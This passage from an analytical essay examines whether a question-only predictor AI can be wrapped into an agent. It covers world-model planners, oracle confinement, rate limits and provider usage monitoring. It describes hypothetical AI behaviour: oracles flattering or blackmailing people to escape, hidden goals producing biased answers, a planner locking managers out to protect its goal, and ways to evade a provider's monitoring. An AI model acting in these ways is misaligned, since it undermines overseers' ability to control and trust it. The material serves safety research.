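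Their formal requirement covers only one kind of action, releasing the Predictor's own answers. But a customer can make many other actions depend on those answers. If the café chain's program orders from B whenever the answer is above 0.9, then asking "what happens if you release 0.95?" also means asking what happens if the chain orders from B.

Selling only a model of correlations would give a provider limited protection, because such a model makes a worse planner but customers can work around its flaws. The hospital could state in each question how ill the patient is. Among equally ill patients, recovery rates already favour treatment, because severity was the only thing distorting the comparison. The hospital could also choose at random which patients to treat for a few weeks and use those records.

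The provider would also lose its guardrail, which needs the predictor's estimate of Q(H | s, do(a)), the planner's query with a harm H in place of the goal. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training to go to queries of this form. Training that makes the predictor a better guardrail therefore probably also makes it a better planner, at least where the harms and the customers' goals involve the same causes and effects.

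### Planners built on language models

Researchers have built this loop several times with a language model as the predictor. They usually call the predictor a *world model*, meaning a model that forecasts how a situation changes after an action. The success rates below come from small or older language models, so they don't indicate what the best systems can do in October 2026. Comparing versions of the same system is more useful.

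*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, WebDreamer, which carries out tasks on websites. At each step, a language model suggests things to click or type, then drops the irrelevant ones. The world model describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action and carries out the one with the highest average.

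The researchers compared WebDreamer with two other agents. A reactive agent picks an action straight from the page. A tree search agent tries out several paths on the site itself, and the researchers reset the site whenever the agent needs to go back. On VisualWebArena, a set of 233 tasks on test copies of websites, the reactive agent succeeded 17.6% of the time, tree search 26.2%, and WebDreamer, with GPT-4o as its world model, between 23% and 24%. Tree search took four to five times as long as WebDreamer. It is also impractical on live websites, where resetting the site to undo an action such as placing an order isn't possible. On 100 tasks on live sites, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37%.

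GPT-4o both predicted and scored in those runs, which makes it hard to say what the predictions contributed. When Gu and colleagues had the scorer rate the suggested actions directly, without predicted results, most of the gain disappeared. They also trained a much smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded interactions, only to describe how pages change. With Dreamer-7B as the world model, the success rate on the live sites was 35%, compared with 31% for the same small model before that training. On VisualWebArena, the rates were 21.9% and 17.2%. The 17.2% was no better than the reactive agent's rate, so the loop didn't help there when the predictor was poor.

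*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separated the roles more cleanly. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, proposed the actions and scored the predicted outcomes. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters predicted how the web page would change. The researchers trained this small model first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the recorded change. Its accuracy, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented changes, rose from 50% to 65%. The whole agent's success rate on WebArena, another set of website tasks, rose from 12.06% to 14.29%.

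That gain is small given how much better the predictor is. The experiment compares two predictors inside the same loop, so it doesn't measure what the loop adds to DeepSeek-V3 alone. It also shows that "reinforcement learning" in a developer's records need not mean that the model learned to act. Here the reward depended on already recorded pages, which the model's answers could not change.

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a system for improving small models that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. The small model only proposes what to search or open next. A *simulator* predicts what each search or page would return, and an *estimator* scores the resulting imagined history. The program carries out the highest-scoring proposal and discards the imagined results of the others.

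The estimator learned from about a million points in recorded research runs. Every point in a run that ended with a wrong answer had a target score of 0. In a successful run, the target was 0.95 to the power of the number of steps remaining, so a point ten steps before the correct answer had a target of about 0.60. Together, the simulator and estimator do what Q(G | s, do(a)) does in the basic planner. Both learned from fixed records, and neither received a reward for the effects of its own output.

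On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, a model with 4 billion parameters went from 13.6% correct to 41.7% when Seer evaluated 32 candidates at each step. A model with 9 billion parameters went from 22.3% to 50.5%. Running each model four times and taking its most common answer gave 21.4% and 35.9%, respectively, and used far more real searches than Seer did.

Zhou and colleagues also took the system apart. With four candidates per step, the GAIA scores were:

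| How the program chooses | 4-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The small model acts alone | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| The estimator scores the candidates with no prediction of results | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| The simulator predicts the results and the estimator scores them | 29.1% | 35.9% |
| The program really carries out all four and the estimator scores the results | 38.8% | 45.6% |

Scoring several proposals added about nine points before any simulation. Predicting the results added another five or six. Knowing the real results added about ten more, which is a rough estimate of how much a perfect simulator would help here. The pattern is less consistent for larger models, and differences of a few points on one benchmark may be noise.

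In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) had one language model predict the result of each move in simple puzzle games, judge the position and choose a move. After each game, the model revised its own written rulebook, and the researchers used wins and losses to train the model itself. It scored 54% at Minesweeper, while an untrained baseline that had the real rules from the start scored 26%. Although the model makes predictions, it fails the model-level test because its developers trained it on the results of its own actions.

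| System | What predicted results | What proposed actions | What scored them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Dreamer-7B or another language model | A language model | GPT-4o |
| RLVR-World (Wu and colleagues) | A 1.5-billion model that only predicted | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Seer (Zhou and colleagues) | A simulator that only predicted | The small agent model | A separate estimator |
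| Cogito, Ergo Ludo (Wang and colleagues) | One model for everything | The same model | The same model |

Each predictor in the table started as a general language model trained on human writing, so none is a predictor in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The experiments show what happens when a model does only the predicting, but they can't show how a Scientist AI would perform in the same role.

### Is a good predictor nearly an agent?

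The coffee program turns a predictor into an agent with a few lines of code. Skeptics of an exemption for predictors sometimes claim that any good predictor is this close to being an agent, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that the claim holds for harder tasks.

**Someone has to propose the candidates.** This is easy for the café chain, which has only three wholesalers to list. A program meant to win a lawsuit would have to choose among all the letters and briefs that anyone could write, and it can't get a prediction for each one. Much of a lawyer's skill lies in thinking of the right argument.

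Another model can make the proposals. In Seer, a model small enough to run on a user's own device did this, and its score tripled when a better judge evaluated its proposals. A customer could also get proposals from the predictor itself by asking what an expert would do in the same position. This might work even if the predictor returns only probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor's answers should in principle contain enough information to recover the word-by-word predictions of an ordinary language model, although they haven't tested this.

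But the results also depend heavily on the proposer. With the same simulator and estimator, and 32 candidates per step, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 41.7% on GAIA and a 397-billion-parameter model reached 72.8%. The large model scored 68.9% on its own. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find on the web, the small model improved only from 1% to 7%. A predictor can only choose among the candidates it is given, and on a hard task even the best of 32 may be poor.

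**Errors compound.** If a model predicts each page correctly 80% of the time, it gets three pages in a row right only about half the time, and ten in a row about one time in nine. WebDreamer (Gu et al.) did best when it looked one step ahead. Its advantage shrank at two and three steps, mainly because the language model suggested clicking buttons that did not exist on the imagined page. All the imagined paths then looked fairly promising, and the scorer could not tell them apart.

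This objection is weaker than it appears, because the program observes the real result after every action. A wrong forecast on Monday doesn't spoil Tuesday's forecast if Tuesday's question starts from what actually happened. Errors build up over the steps the program imagines between observations, and a planner that looks one step ahead imagines only one. Seer also looked just one step ahead in these tests. It relied on the estimator to judge the more distant future, and it gained from considering more candidates rather than longer chains. But the program can't undo some mistakes after observing their results, such as placing a large order with the wrong firm.

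Choosing the action with the highest predicted success rate favours actions that the predictor overrates, and this effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose ten actions all have a true success rate of 50%, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by ten points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 65% on average. Something similar may have happened to one 35-billion-parameter model in Seer, which scored 62.1% on GAIA with four candidates and 64.1% with eight, but only 57.3% with 32, the same as without Seer.

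Zhou and colleagues compared the estimator's choices with those of GPT-5.5, which they had given the correct answers. For the largest agent on GAIA, the two agreed on 25% of choices among four candidates and 10% among 32. Picking at random from four different candidates would also give 25% agreement. This suggests that the estimator chose poorly, though some of the disagreements may have been between equally good candidates.

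**A model that was not trained to act may be a poor core for an agent.** *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li et al., 2024) found that tuning language models with human feedback to behave as assistants made them worse at predicting ordinary text. If training a model to act makes it worse at predicting, a model that only predicts may lack something an agent needs.

Results from household tasks in a text-based simulator seem to support this. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, report that a 7-billion-parameter model completed 14.8% of the tasks when they simply asked it to act, and 31.2% when they prompted it to reason before each action. Nearly all the improvement from training came from reinforcement learning on its actions, which raised the completion rate to 77.6%. When they also trained it to predict what it would observe next, the rate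 rose to 80.6%.

Lu and colleagues' experiment, however, doesn't show how well the same model would have done as the predictor in a loop. They asked the model what to do, and their agent predicted no outcomes before it acted. In a planner, the model predicts what would happen and ordinary code chooses the action. Li and colleagues' finding could even help someone who builds planners, because the model without assistant training would be the better forecaster, and the program doesn't need it to be good at anything else.

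Later results support a division of labour like this. Dreamer-7B was trained only to describe changes on web pages, and it worked better as the core of WebDreamer than its base model did. Zhou and colleagues also had the small agent models imagine and score results themselves, using prompts alone. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.3% without this step and 8.0% with it. With the trained simulator and estimator, it scored 18.8%, so the improvement came from better prediction and scoring rather than from the loop itself.

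A fair test would use the same tasks and the same model size to compare a planner built on a pure predictor with a model trained to act. None of these experiments does that. Learning to act raised the score of Lu and colleagues' model from 14.8% to 77.6%, a far larger gain in percentage points than any in the planning experiments, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The claim that a good predictor is nearly an agent seems right when the list of possible actions is short, the goal is easy to state and check, and the predictor can answer "what if" questions on the subject. Ordering inventory and choosing which shares to buy both meet these conditions. The claim seems exaggerated for open-ended work, where the customer also needs a source of good proposals. Finding one is probably not much of an obstacle in 2026, when anyone can rent or download a capable language model.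 The customer's proposer can be much weaker than the predictor and still benefit from it, as the small models in Seer did. It is unknown what a weak proposer could do with a predictor far better than any of these simulators.

### A goal in plain code

When the customer's program specifies the goal, the danger comes from that goal rather than a hidden one, even if the customer isn't malicious. Suppose managers sometimes cancel the coffee program's orders, and these cancellations are the main reason cafés run out. A language model that proposes actions might suggest changing the password so that managers can't cancel. The predictor correctly predicts that this makes full stockrooms more likely, and the program does it. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and seeking power are useful for almost any goal, so any system that optimizes hard enough for a goal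 will tend towards them. Those arguments apply to the loop as well as to a trained agent, because they depend on the search for the best action, not on where the goal is written down.

When the goal is written in code, anyone with access to the program can read it, correct it and see which actions the program considered. If the program can choose only among three wholesalers and waiting, it cannot choose to change the password. A customer who lets a language model write the list of actions loses that protection. This may also bring back the danger of hidden goals, because a language model with a preference of its own could leave out actions it disfavours, and inspecting the predictor would not reveal this.

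The predictor's provider may not be able to read the goal either. In the basic planner, G appears in every question, so the provider could at least look for suspicious questions. But a customer can leave G out, ask only what each action would lead to, and score the results on its own machines. Seer already works this way. Its simulator receives a single search or page request, without the user's question or anything that came before it.

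## What is prevented by removing tool calls, memory and open-ended answers

A provider that can't know its customers' goals can still control what its interface accepts and returns. It can refuse to handle tool calls, store nothing between questions, and return a number or a single word instead of free text. An interface with all three limits is a *question-only interface*. It takes a question, returns an answer or a probability, and does nothing else. These limits would suit a regulator because an inspector could check them on the provider's servers without visiting any customers.

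Removing tool calls, memory and open-ended answers works only while the provider runs the model, since a customer with a copy of the weights can build any interface to it. Even when the provider keeps the weights private, a customer's own code can restore much of what each limit removes.

### Tool calls

When a language model "uses a tool", it writes a request, and ordinary code outside the model carries it out. *How to Write an Agent* (evilsocket, 2025), a developer's tutorial, gives the example of a model that returns a few lines of structured text with the name of a function, "get_current_weather", and a location, San Francisco. No lookup happens until a separate program reads the text and calls a weather service. That program then passes the result back to the model and either repeats the cycle or stops.

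Tool calling makes it easier for a customer to connect a model to programs that act on its output. The provider's interface accepts a list of functions along with the question, and the provider has usually trained the model to write requests in a fixed format that code can read reliably. Some providers also run a few tools, such as web search, on their own servers. Without tool calling, the customer loses this help but can still have a program read what the model writes and act on it.

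Programmers were doing this before the feature existed. In *ReAct* (2022), researchers gave a language model a few worked examples in which people had typed out their thoughts next to the actions they took, and the model continued in the same style. The paper writes the enlarged set of possible moves as

Â = A ∪ L

A contains the actions that the environment accepts, such as a search, and L is all of language. A thought from L changes nothing outside the conversation, while an action from A is text that a program recognizes and executes. AutoGPT followed in spring 2023, before OpenAI offered function calling in June. Its code prompted the model to write the next command in a set format and then looked for that command in the reply.

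A more recent program, mini-SWE-agent, needs even less. It fixes bugs in software and comes from the Princeton and Stanford researchers behind SWE-bench, a family of programming tests. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how it works. The program prompts the model for the next step, extracts the command from the reply, and runs it in a shell (the software that carries out typed commands on a computer). It then sends the output back to the model and repeats this until the task is done. The core loop is about 100 lines long, while the whole package is about 9,000 lines according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). The loop needs only text from the model, and the project page claims that mini-SWE-agent therefore works with any language model.

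In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that human reviewers had checked. It later reached 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Version 2 switched to tool calls, so more recent scores, such as the 97.0% that Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, may not show what models can do without tool calls.

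Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* since September 2026. OpenAI had reported in February that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that more than half of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. The exact scores therefore mean little, but the program still ran commands and edited code for hundreds of tasks without a tool-calling interface.

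Losing a convenient format may still lower performance somewhat. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses another set of programming tasks to compare two scaffolds, OpenAI's own coding program Codex CLI and Terminus-2, which gives the model only a bare command line. GPT-5 scored 25 points lower on the bare command line, and the later GPT-5.4 only 4 points lower. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 lost 12 and 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the bare command line than Anthropic had reported for it. The two scaffolds differ in many ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about tool calls, but it suggests that a stripped-down interface hinders weaker models more than stronger ones.

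All these programs use models that write free text. A predictor that returns only a probability can't write a command in any format, but the customer's program may not need one. The café chain's program received only the number 0.83, and its own code placed the order, so a ban on tool calls would not change that program.

### Memory

The claim that an AI "has no memory" could mean that the model carries nothing over between questions or that the provider stores no conversations. In both cases, the customer can still keep a record and send it with each new question.

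Like LawZero's Predictor, ordinary language models are mostly stateless, because their weights stay fixed between calls. When a chatbot appears to remember earlier messages, software has sent them to the model again. Either the provider or the customer can store those messages. For example, mini-SWE-agent adds each command and its output to a list and passes the whole list to the model at the next step, so it would work the same if the provider stopped storing conversations.

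Resending the whole record at every step gets expensive on long tasks. If each step adds 1,000 words, the program sends 1,000 words at the first step and 50,000 at the fiftieth. That comes to 1,275,000 words over 50 steps, about 25 times as many as sending each step once. The provider can charge by the word or limit the length of a question, and Bengio and colleagues define their Predictor for queries of bounded length. But a customer can shorten the record to a summary, and many tasks need very little of it. The coffee program's memory, for example, is a stock file and a table of past deliveries.

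Many language models produce working notes before they answer, and a provider may withhold some or all of them from customers. Retaining such notes was one of the two changes that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If the provider deletes the notes after every answer, customers can replace them only in part, because they can't resend notes they never received.

Bengio and colleagues have a different reason for making their Predictor stateless. Serious harm would require many false "safe" verdicts, which would have to be consistent with one another and with whatever cover story explains them. A stateless Predictor cannot keep a record of which false answers it has given and to whom, so it would have to work out from each question alone which false answer fitted the plan. They count this as a protection in addition to training that ignores consequences.

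A stateless Predictor can still make errors that follow a fixed pattern. If training left it with a tendency to understate the danger of one chemical, every answer about that chemical would be wrong in the same direction, even without memory. A customer's program can also resend earlier answers as part of a new question, and a Predictor with a hidden goal could in principle use them as notes to itself. LawZero could forbid this in a scaffold it wrote, but it has no such control over a customer's scaffold.

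All of this concerns hidden goals. A customer's goal is in the customer's own code, so making the model stateless does not erase it.

A provider can run a model that keeps no memory between calls and still log every question, which it would need to do to notice a program calling the model in a loop. A rule that a provider must "store nothing" would protect customers' privacy but would eliminate that evidence.

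### What oracle designers wanted from short answers

Restricting the form of the answer is the oldest of the three ideas. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. They reviewed ways to confine an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because its answers affect the world. An oracle trying to escape could flatter, bribe or blackmail the people who read its answers.

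Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) modelled this worry mathematically in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. Such an oracle will always give an answer that gets it released. They proposed two designs that would be safe even in this case.

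Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a chance event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The rest of the time, the designers shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o)

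I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people see it. F is the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a score, such as −(F − o)², that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because its reward is zero whenever people read the answer.

In a test of this idea, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a public forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict what profits would be if its forecasts stayed secret, so its error fell to zero when nobody saw them but not when people did.

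Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this is the wrong world to ask about, because people who consult an oracle know they will read the answer. In the example, a public forecast of 10.5 would come true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5) and a forecast of 6 would not. But where several forecasts would come true, as in the trading case, an oracle with a hidden goal could pick the one that best served that goal. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range fixed by a rule instead of a single number. For this company, the range would presumably run from 6, the profit with no forecast, to 10.5.

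The counterfactual design is useful, especially for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good warning about a future risk should prove false, because people act on it. But the design does little to limit a customer's loop. Whether wholesaler B delivers by Friday hardly depends on whether anyone reads the forecast, so the coffee program would get the same useful numbers from a counterfactual oracle.

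Scoring an oracle only when its answers are hidden might get in the way of customers with more unusual plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer is hidden, so that the automatic system has a result to score. A planner that compares ten actions would need real results for actions it might never have taken. This restriction comes from how the oracle learns, and doesn't apply to a Predictor that learns from a fixed body of data.

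### A list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the AI's answers to a list that the designers believe is safe. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no", and it's hard to see how an AI could use either word to persuade anyone to release it. The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

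One of their examples is a list of companies on a stock exchange, with the implied question of which share will do best next week. If L is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen share turns out to have, the oracle receives

reward = (L − r) / (L − 1)

With 100 companies, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.91 for the tenth best, and 0 for the worst. People read the answer and act on it before anyone knows the result. Under the model-level test this oracle is an agent, because its reward depends on events that its own answers help to cause. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this risk because they have already assumed that the oracle has a bad goal, and they rely on the short list to contain it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this older approach of confining an AI that already has goals with their own aim of training one that is unlikely to acquire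 any.

The stock example also shows that restricting answers to an approved list does not prevent a customer from building an agent. A customer could write a program that, every Monday, buys the share the model names and sells it on Friday. Each answer would come from the approved list, but the model and the program together would be an agent that pursues profit for as long as it has money.

A short answer can also have a larger effect when programs act on it automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming a possibility makes it much more likely, because the oracle then determines the result. One person who reads the name of a share might buy a little of it, but ten thousand programs that all buy it at once could push the price up by themselves. Whether a list of allowed answers is safe therefore depends on what customers do with the answers. Even "yes" may be unsafe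 if a program treats it as permission to run any command that another AI proposes.

### How much an answer can convey

Information theory gives a way to compare the forms of answer. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the answer conveys on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is one half and about 0.47 when p is 0.9, because somebody who already expects "yes" learns less from hearing it. A yes-or-no answer therefore conveys one bit at most.

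One bit is very little, but bits add up quickly over several questions. Suppose a customer has 1,000 possible suppliers and wants the best one. The program numbers them and asks whether the best is among the first 500. Either answer leaves 500, and each further question cuts the remaining suppliers roughly in half, so ten questions are enough to find the best one. Nine would not always be enough, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 cases, while ten can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

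This works only if the predictor can answer a question about a whole group of suppliers and is right every time. If each answer is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60%.

| Form of answer | The most it can convey | Questions needed to find the best of 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Free text of 500 tokens (pieces of words), from a vocabulary of 65,536 | 8,000 bits | 1 |
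| A choice from a list of 1,000 | About 10 bits | 1 |
| A probability to two decimal places | About 6.7 bits | 10 about groups, or 1,000 about single options |
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 10 about groups |

The middle column matters most for hidden goals because it limits how much an AI could hide in one answer. Combining answers weakens this limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10. The designers could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half would count as safe, but the two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if someone could check the first half and settle the oracle's reward before asking for the second. A customer's loop combines answers repeatedly, probably without any such check.

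The right-hand column is more relevant for goals that customers supply, and there even the tightest limit multiplies the number of questions by only ten. The number of bits is also a poor measure of an answer's value, since a one-bit answer to "Will this bridge hold?" could be worth millions. And these limits apply only to the model's answers. The customer can still put a long plan into the question and ask for the probability that it succeeds, which is all a simple planner's decision rule requires.

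A predictor that returns only probabilities instead of free text is no longer a convenient source of plans. A customer who wants to win a contract can use it to estimate a bid's chance of success, but needs a separate source of proposals to draft the bid, as in Seer.

The customer could also try to recover text from the probabilities, which Bengio and colleagues think is possible in principle. Given an unfinished text, the customer can write statements that are each true if the text continues with a particular token, then use the Predictor's probabilities for those statements to find the likely next token. Narrowing down 65,536 possible tokens by halves takes 16 questions, so producing 500 tokens, about a page of text, would take 8,000 questions instead of the one needed with a free-text interface. At a tenth of a second per question, that would take more than 13 minutes.

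A bare probability is less useful to honest users, because a doctor who receives a figure of 0.7 will want to know the reasons for it, as will an inspector. Bengio and colleagues' design can return the intermediate statements that the Predictor relied on, so that people can audit its reasoning. But a planner could also use an explanation of why a plan would fail to fix the plan. A provider could show explanations only to inspectors or vetted customers, and give everyone else just the probability.

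### Why keep the limits?

A question-only interface is still useful even though customers can rebuild much of what it removes, partly because the provider doesn't hold customers' passwords or act for them. If the provider placed coffee orders itself, it would hold the wholesale account details of every café chain that signed up and run the orders on its own servers. A hidden goal in the model, a programming error or a break-in could then affect all those accounts at once. With a question-only interface, the provider holds no account details, and a bad answer can do harm only through what each customer's code does with it. In the coffee program, the most harm a bad answer can do is cause an order to be placed with the wrong one of three wholesalers.

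This is mostly protection against hidden goals and accidents. A customer with a harmful goal has passwords of their own.

The limits also make agents more expensive to build and run. The customer has to write the loop, store the history, find a source of proposals and pay for the extra questions. The added cost is small for a simple task, and if somebody publishes their work, others can reuse it. For example, mini-SWE-agent is free to download, and its project page lists Meta, NVIDIA and IBM among its users. EvalScope's *swe_bench_verified_mini_agentic*, a ready-made test built on the same loop, has a plain-text mode for models that don't support function calling. The extra cost is therefore unlikely to stop a determined customer. It matters more for tasks that need a lot of text or many steps of lookahead, particularly if the provider also caps the number of queries.

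Requiring even a little extra work to build an agent could prevent some that nobody fully intended. If the provider's website has a switch labelled "let the model place orders", a busy manager may turn it on without thinking about what the model could do overnight. With a question-only interface, someone has to write or install a program that acts on the model's answers, although in 2026 a coding assistant can produce a short one in minutes.

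That program also makes it clearer who is responsible. When a provider's model chooses a function and the provider's server runs it in pursuit of a customer's goal, the provider and the customer can each blame the other for the result. If the provider returns only 0.83, whoever wrote the code that turned this number into an order is responsible for that rule. This may be the café chain or an integrator, a firm that builds a product on the predictor and sells it to café chains. A law could impose duties on that firm, and a court could ask to see the code.

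But somebody has to find the firm first, and the question about 40 kg of coffee from wholesaler B can look the same whether a manager or a program will act on the answer.

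## Rate limits and usage records as signs of a program in a loop

Before asking any customer for code, a provider can check its own records for signs of a program. It can also set a *rate limit*, a cap on how many queries each customer may send, such as 1,000 a day or 10 a minute. The cap restricts even the programs that the provider fails to notice.

### What a rate limit bounds

A rate limit caps how many decisions a program can make in a day but does not prevent it from making decisions. By the query counts given earlier, a limit of 1,000 queries a day allows a simple planner with 10 candidate actions to make 100 decisions a day if it looks one step ahead, about 9 if it looks two steps ahead, and less than one if it looks three steps ahead. The coffee program makes one decision each morning using three queries, which is 0.3% of this limit.

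A customer can also raise the number of one-step decisions from 100 to 333 a day within the same allowance by having a small language model on their own computer discard the seven least promising of every ten candidates. A decision gets worse only when the small model discards the best candidate.

Whether 100 decisions a day is enough depends on the task. A trading program that reconsiders its position every second, over a trading day of six and a half hours, makes 23,400 decisions and needs 234,000 queries. Under the cap it could decide about once every four minutes, by which time a faster rival has probably taken the profit. Someone who has broken into a computer network is usually in a hurry too, because the owner may notice and shut them out. (A patient intruder who acts once a day would lose much less.)

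Slowness hardly matters for a purchase, which may take only one decision. A firm that plans its week every Sunday can spread its queries over the preceding seven days. This gives it 7,000 queries, enough for six complete three-step searches of 1,110 queries each. A swindler planning a fraud over several months would also have enough time.

The period over which the provider counts requests also matters. A limit of 1,000 requests a day lets a program send all 1,000 in one minute, which might be enough for a short attack. A limit of 10 a minute prevents that but allows 14,400 a day. A provider worried about both bursts and deep planning needs both limits.

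Rate limits and usage records apply to goals that customers supply. A limit on each customer does little about a hidden goal in the model, because a model with such a goal can give a few biased answers to every customer.

### Bulk users and slow agents

A rate limit mostly hurts honest customers with large workloads. A laboratory that wants to score 100,000 molecules for toxicity would need 100 days under the cap. The provider could raise the laboratory's limit to 100,000 a day, but a planner with the same limit could make 10,000 one-step decisions a day, so the provider would have to know which customers are laboratories and what they do with the larger allowance.

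The laboratory's program also runs in a loop: it takes a molecule from a list, queries the AI about it, stores the answer and moves on. But it does nothing else with the answers until a chemist reads the ranking. The coffee program sends only three queries a day, yet it is an agentic system, at least under the lower bar for the system-level test. Query volume is therefore a poor way to tell agentic systems from non-agentic ones.

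A high query count is a poor sign that a customer is breaking a provider's rules. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, and 50 of them run programs that break its rules. The provider raises an alarm whenever a customer sends more than a certain number of queries in a day.

| Queries a day that trigger an alarm | Violators flagged, out of 50 | Other customers flagged, out of 9,950 | Share of alarms that are correct |
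|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 45 | 2,985 | 1.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 30 | 995 | 2.9% |
| More than 10,000 | 10 | 199 | 4.8% |

Raising the threshold to 10,000 queries makes the flags slightly more reliable, but the provider then misses 40 of the 50 violators and is still wrong about 95% of the customers it flags.

A better detector would help, though less than one might expect. Let b be the *base rate*, the share of customers who break the rules. Let t be the share of violators that the detector flags, and f the share of other customers that it flags by mistake. Then

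share of alarms that are correct = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

When few customers break the rules, most of a detector's alarms can be false, even if it catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. With 10,000 customers and a base rate of 0.5%, as in the table, it flags 45 violators and about 100 innocent customers, so 31% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 4% if only 5 of the 10,000 break the rules, and rises to 91% if 1,000 do.

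The base rate of violations depends on what the rules forbid. If the exemption for predictors barred any program from acting on an answer without a person's approval, many ordinary firms would violate it, and most alarms might be correct but concern something trivial, such as coffee orders. If the rules barred only harmful goals, violators would probably be rare and most alarms false.

False alarms do less harm if the provider's response is mild. A provider can easily send 145 emails asking what a program is for, but automatically closing 145 accounts would cut off about 100 innocent customers from a service they may depend on. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged activity until the provider can confirm that the user approved it, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud.

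### What the provider can see

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a company hosting a language model keeps the text it receives and returns, the time, a session number and the customer's account. The company does not see the customer's tools, what the customer's code did to the text before sending it, or any action that follows. In the coffee case, the provider would have a record of three questions sent at six in the morning and the three probabilities it returned, but not of whether anyone placed an order.

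The text of the questions can still reveal a lot. Three questions that differ only in the wholesaler's name suggest that someone is comparing options, and the same wording every morning suggests a template. Feedback from earlier answers is a stronger clue. Suppose Monday's answers favour wholesaler A, and Tuesday's question lists a new delivery due from A. If this happens every week, somebody is acting on the answers. The laboratory wrote its list of molecules in advance, so its questions would show no such pattern. Feedback therefore separates these two customers much better than volume does.

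But feedback can't show whether a program or a manager placed the orders. A customer can also hide the feedback by stating only the current stock or by sending questions through several accounts. *Magnet* (2026) presents a method for detecting misuse spread over many separate sessions, but the method works one user ID at a time and assumes that the attacker doesn't divide the activity among accounts.

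The format of a request can also reveal what a customer's program does. If the program lists a function called "place_order" for tool calls, it is almost certainly meant to place orders. A question-only interface removes that list, so the provider has more difficulty noticing agents.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what a provider can learn from usage records. Anthropic sells the Claude language models, which are not predictors in the strict sense. The paper draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through the public API, and on sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

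Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls on the API. About 80% of all calls came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

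Anthropic could see much more of Claude Code, because it writes the scaffold. The typical stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so many of them seem to have been watching even when they weren't approving each step.

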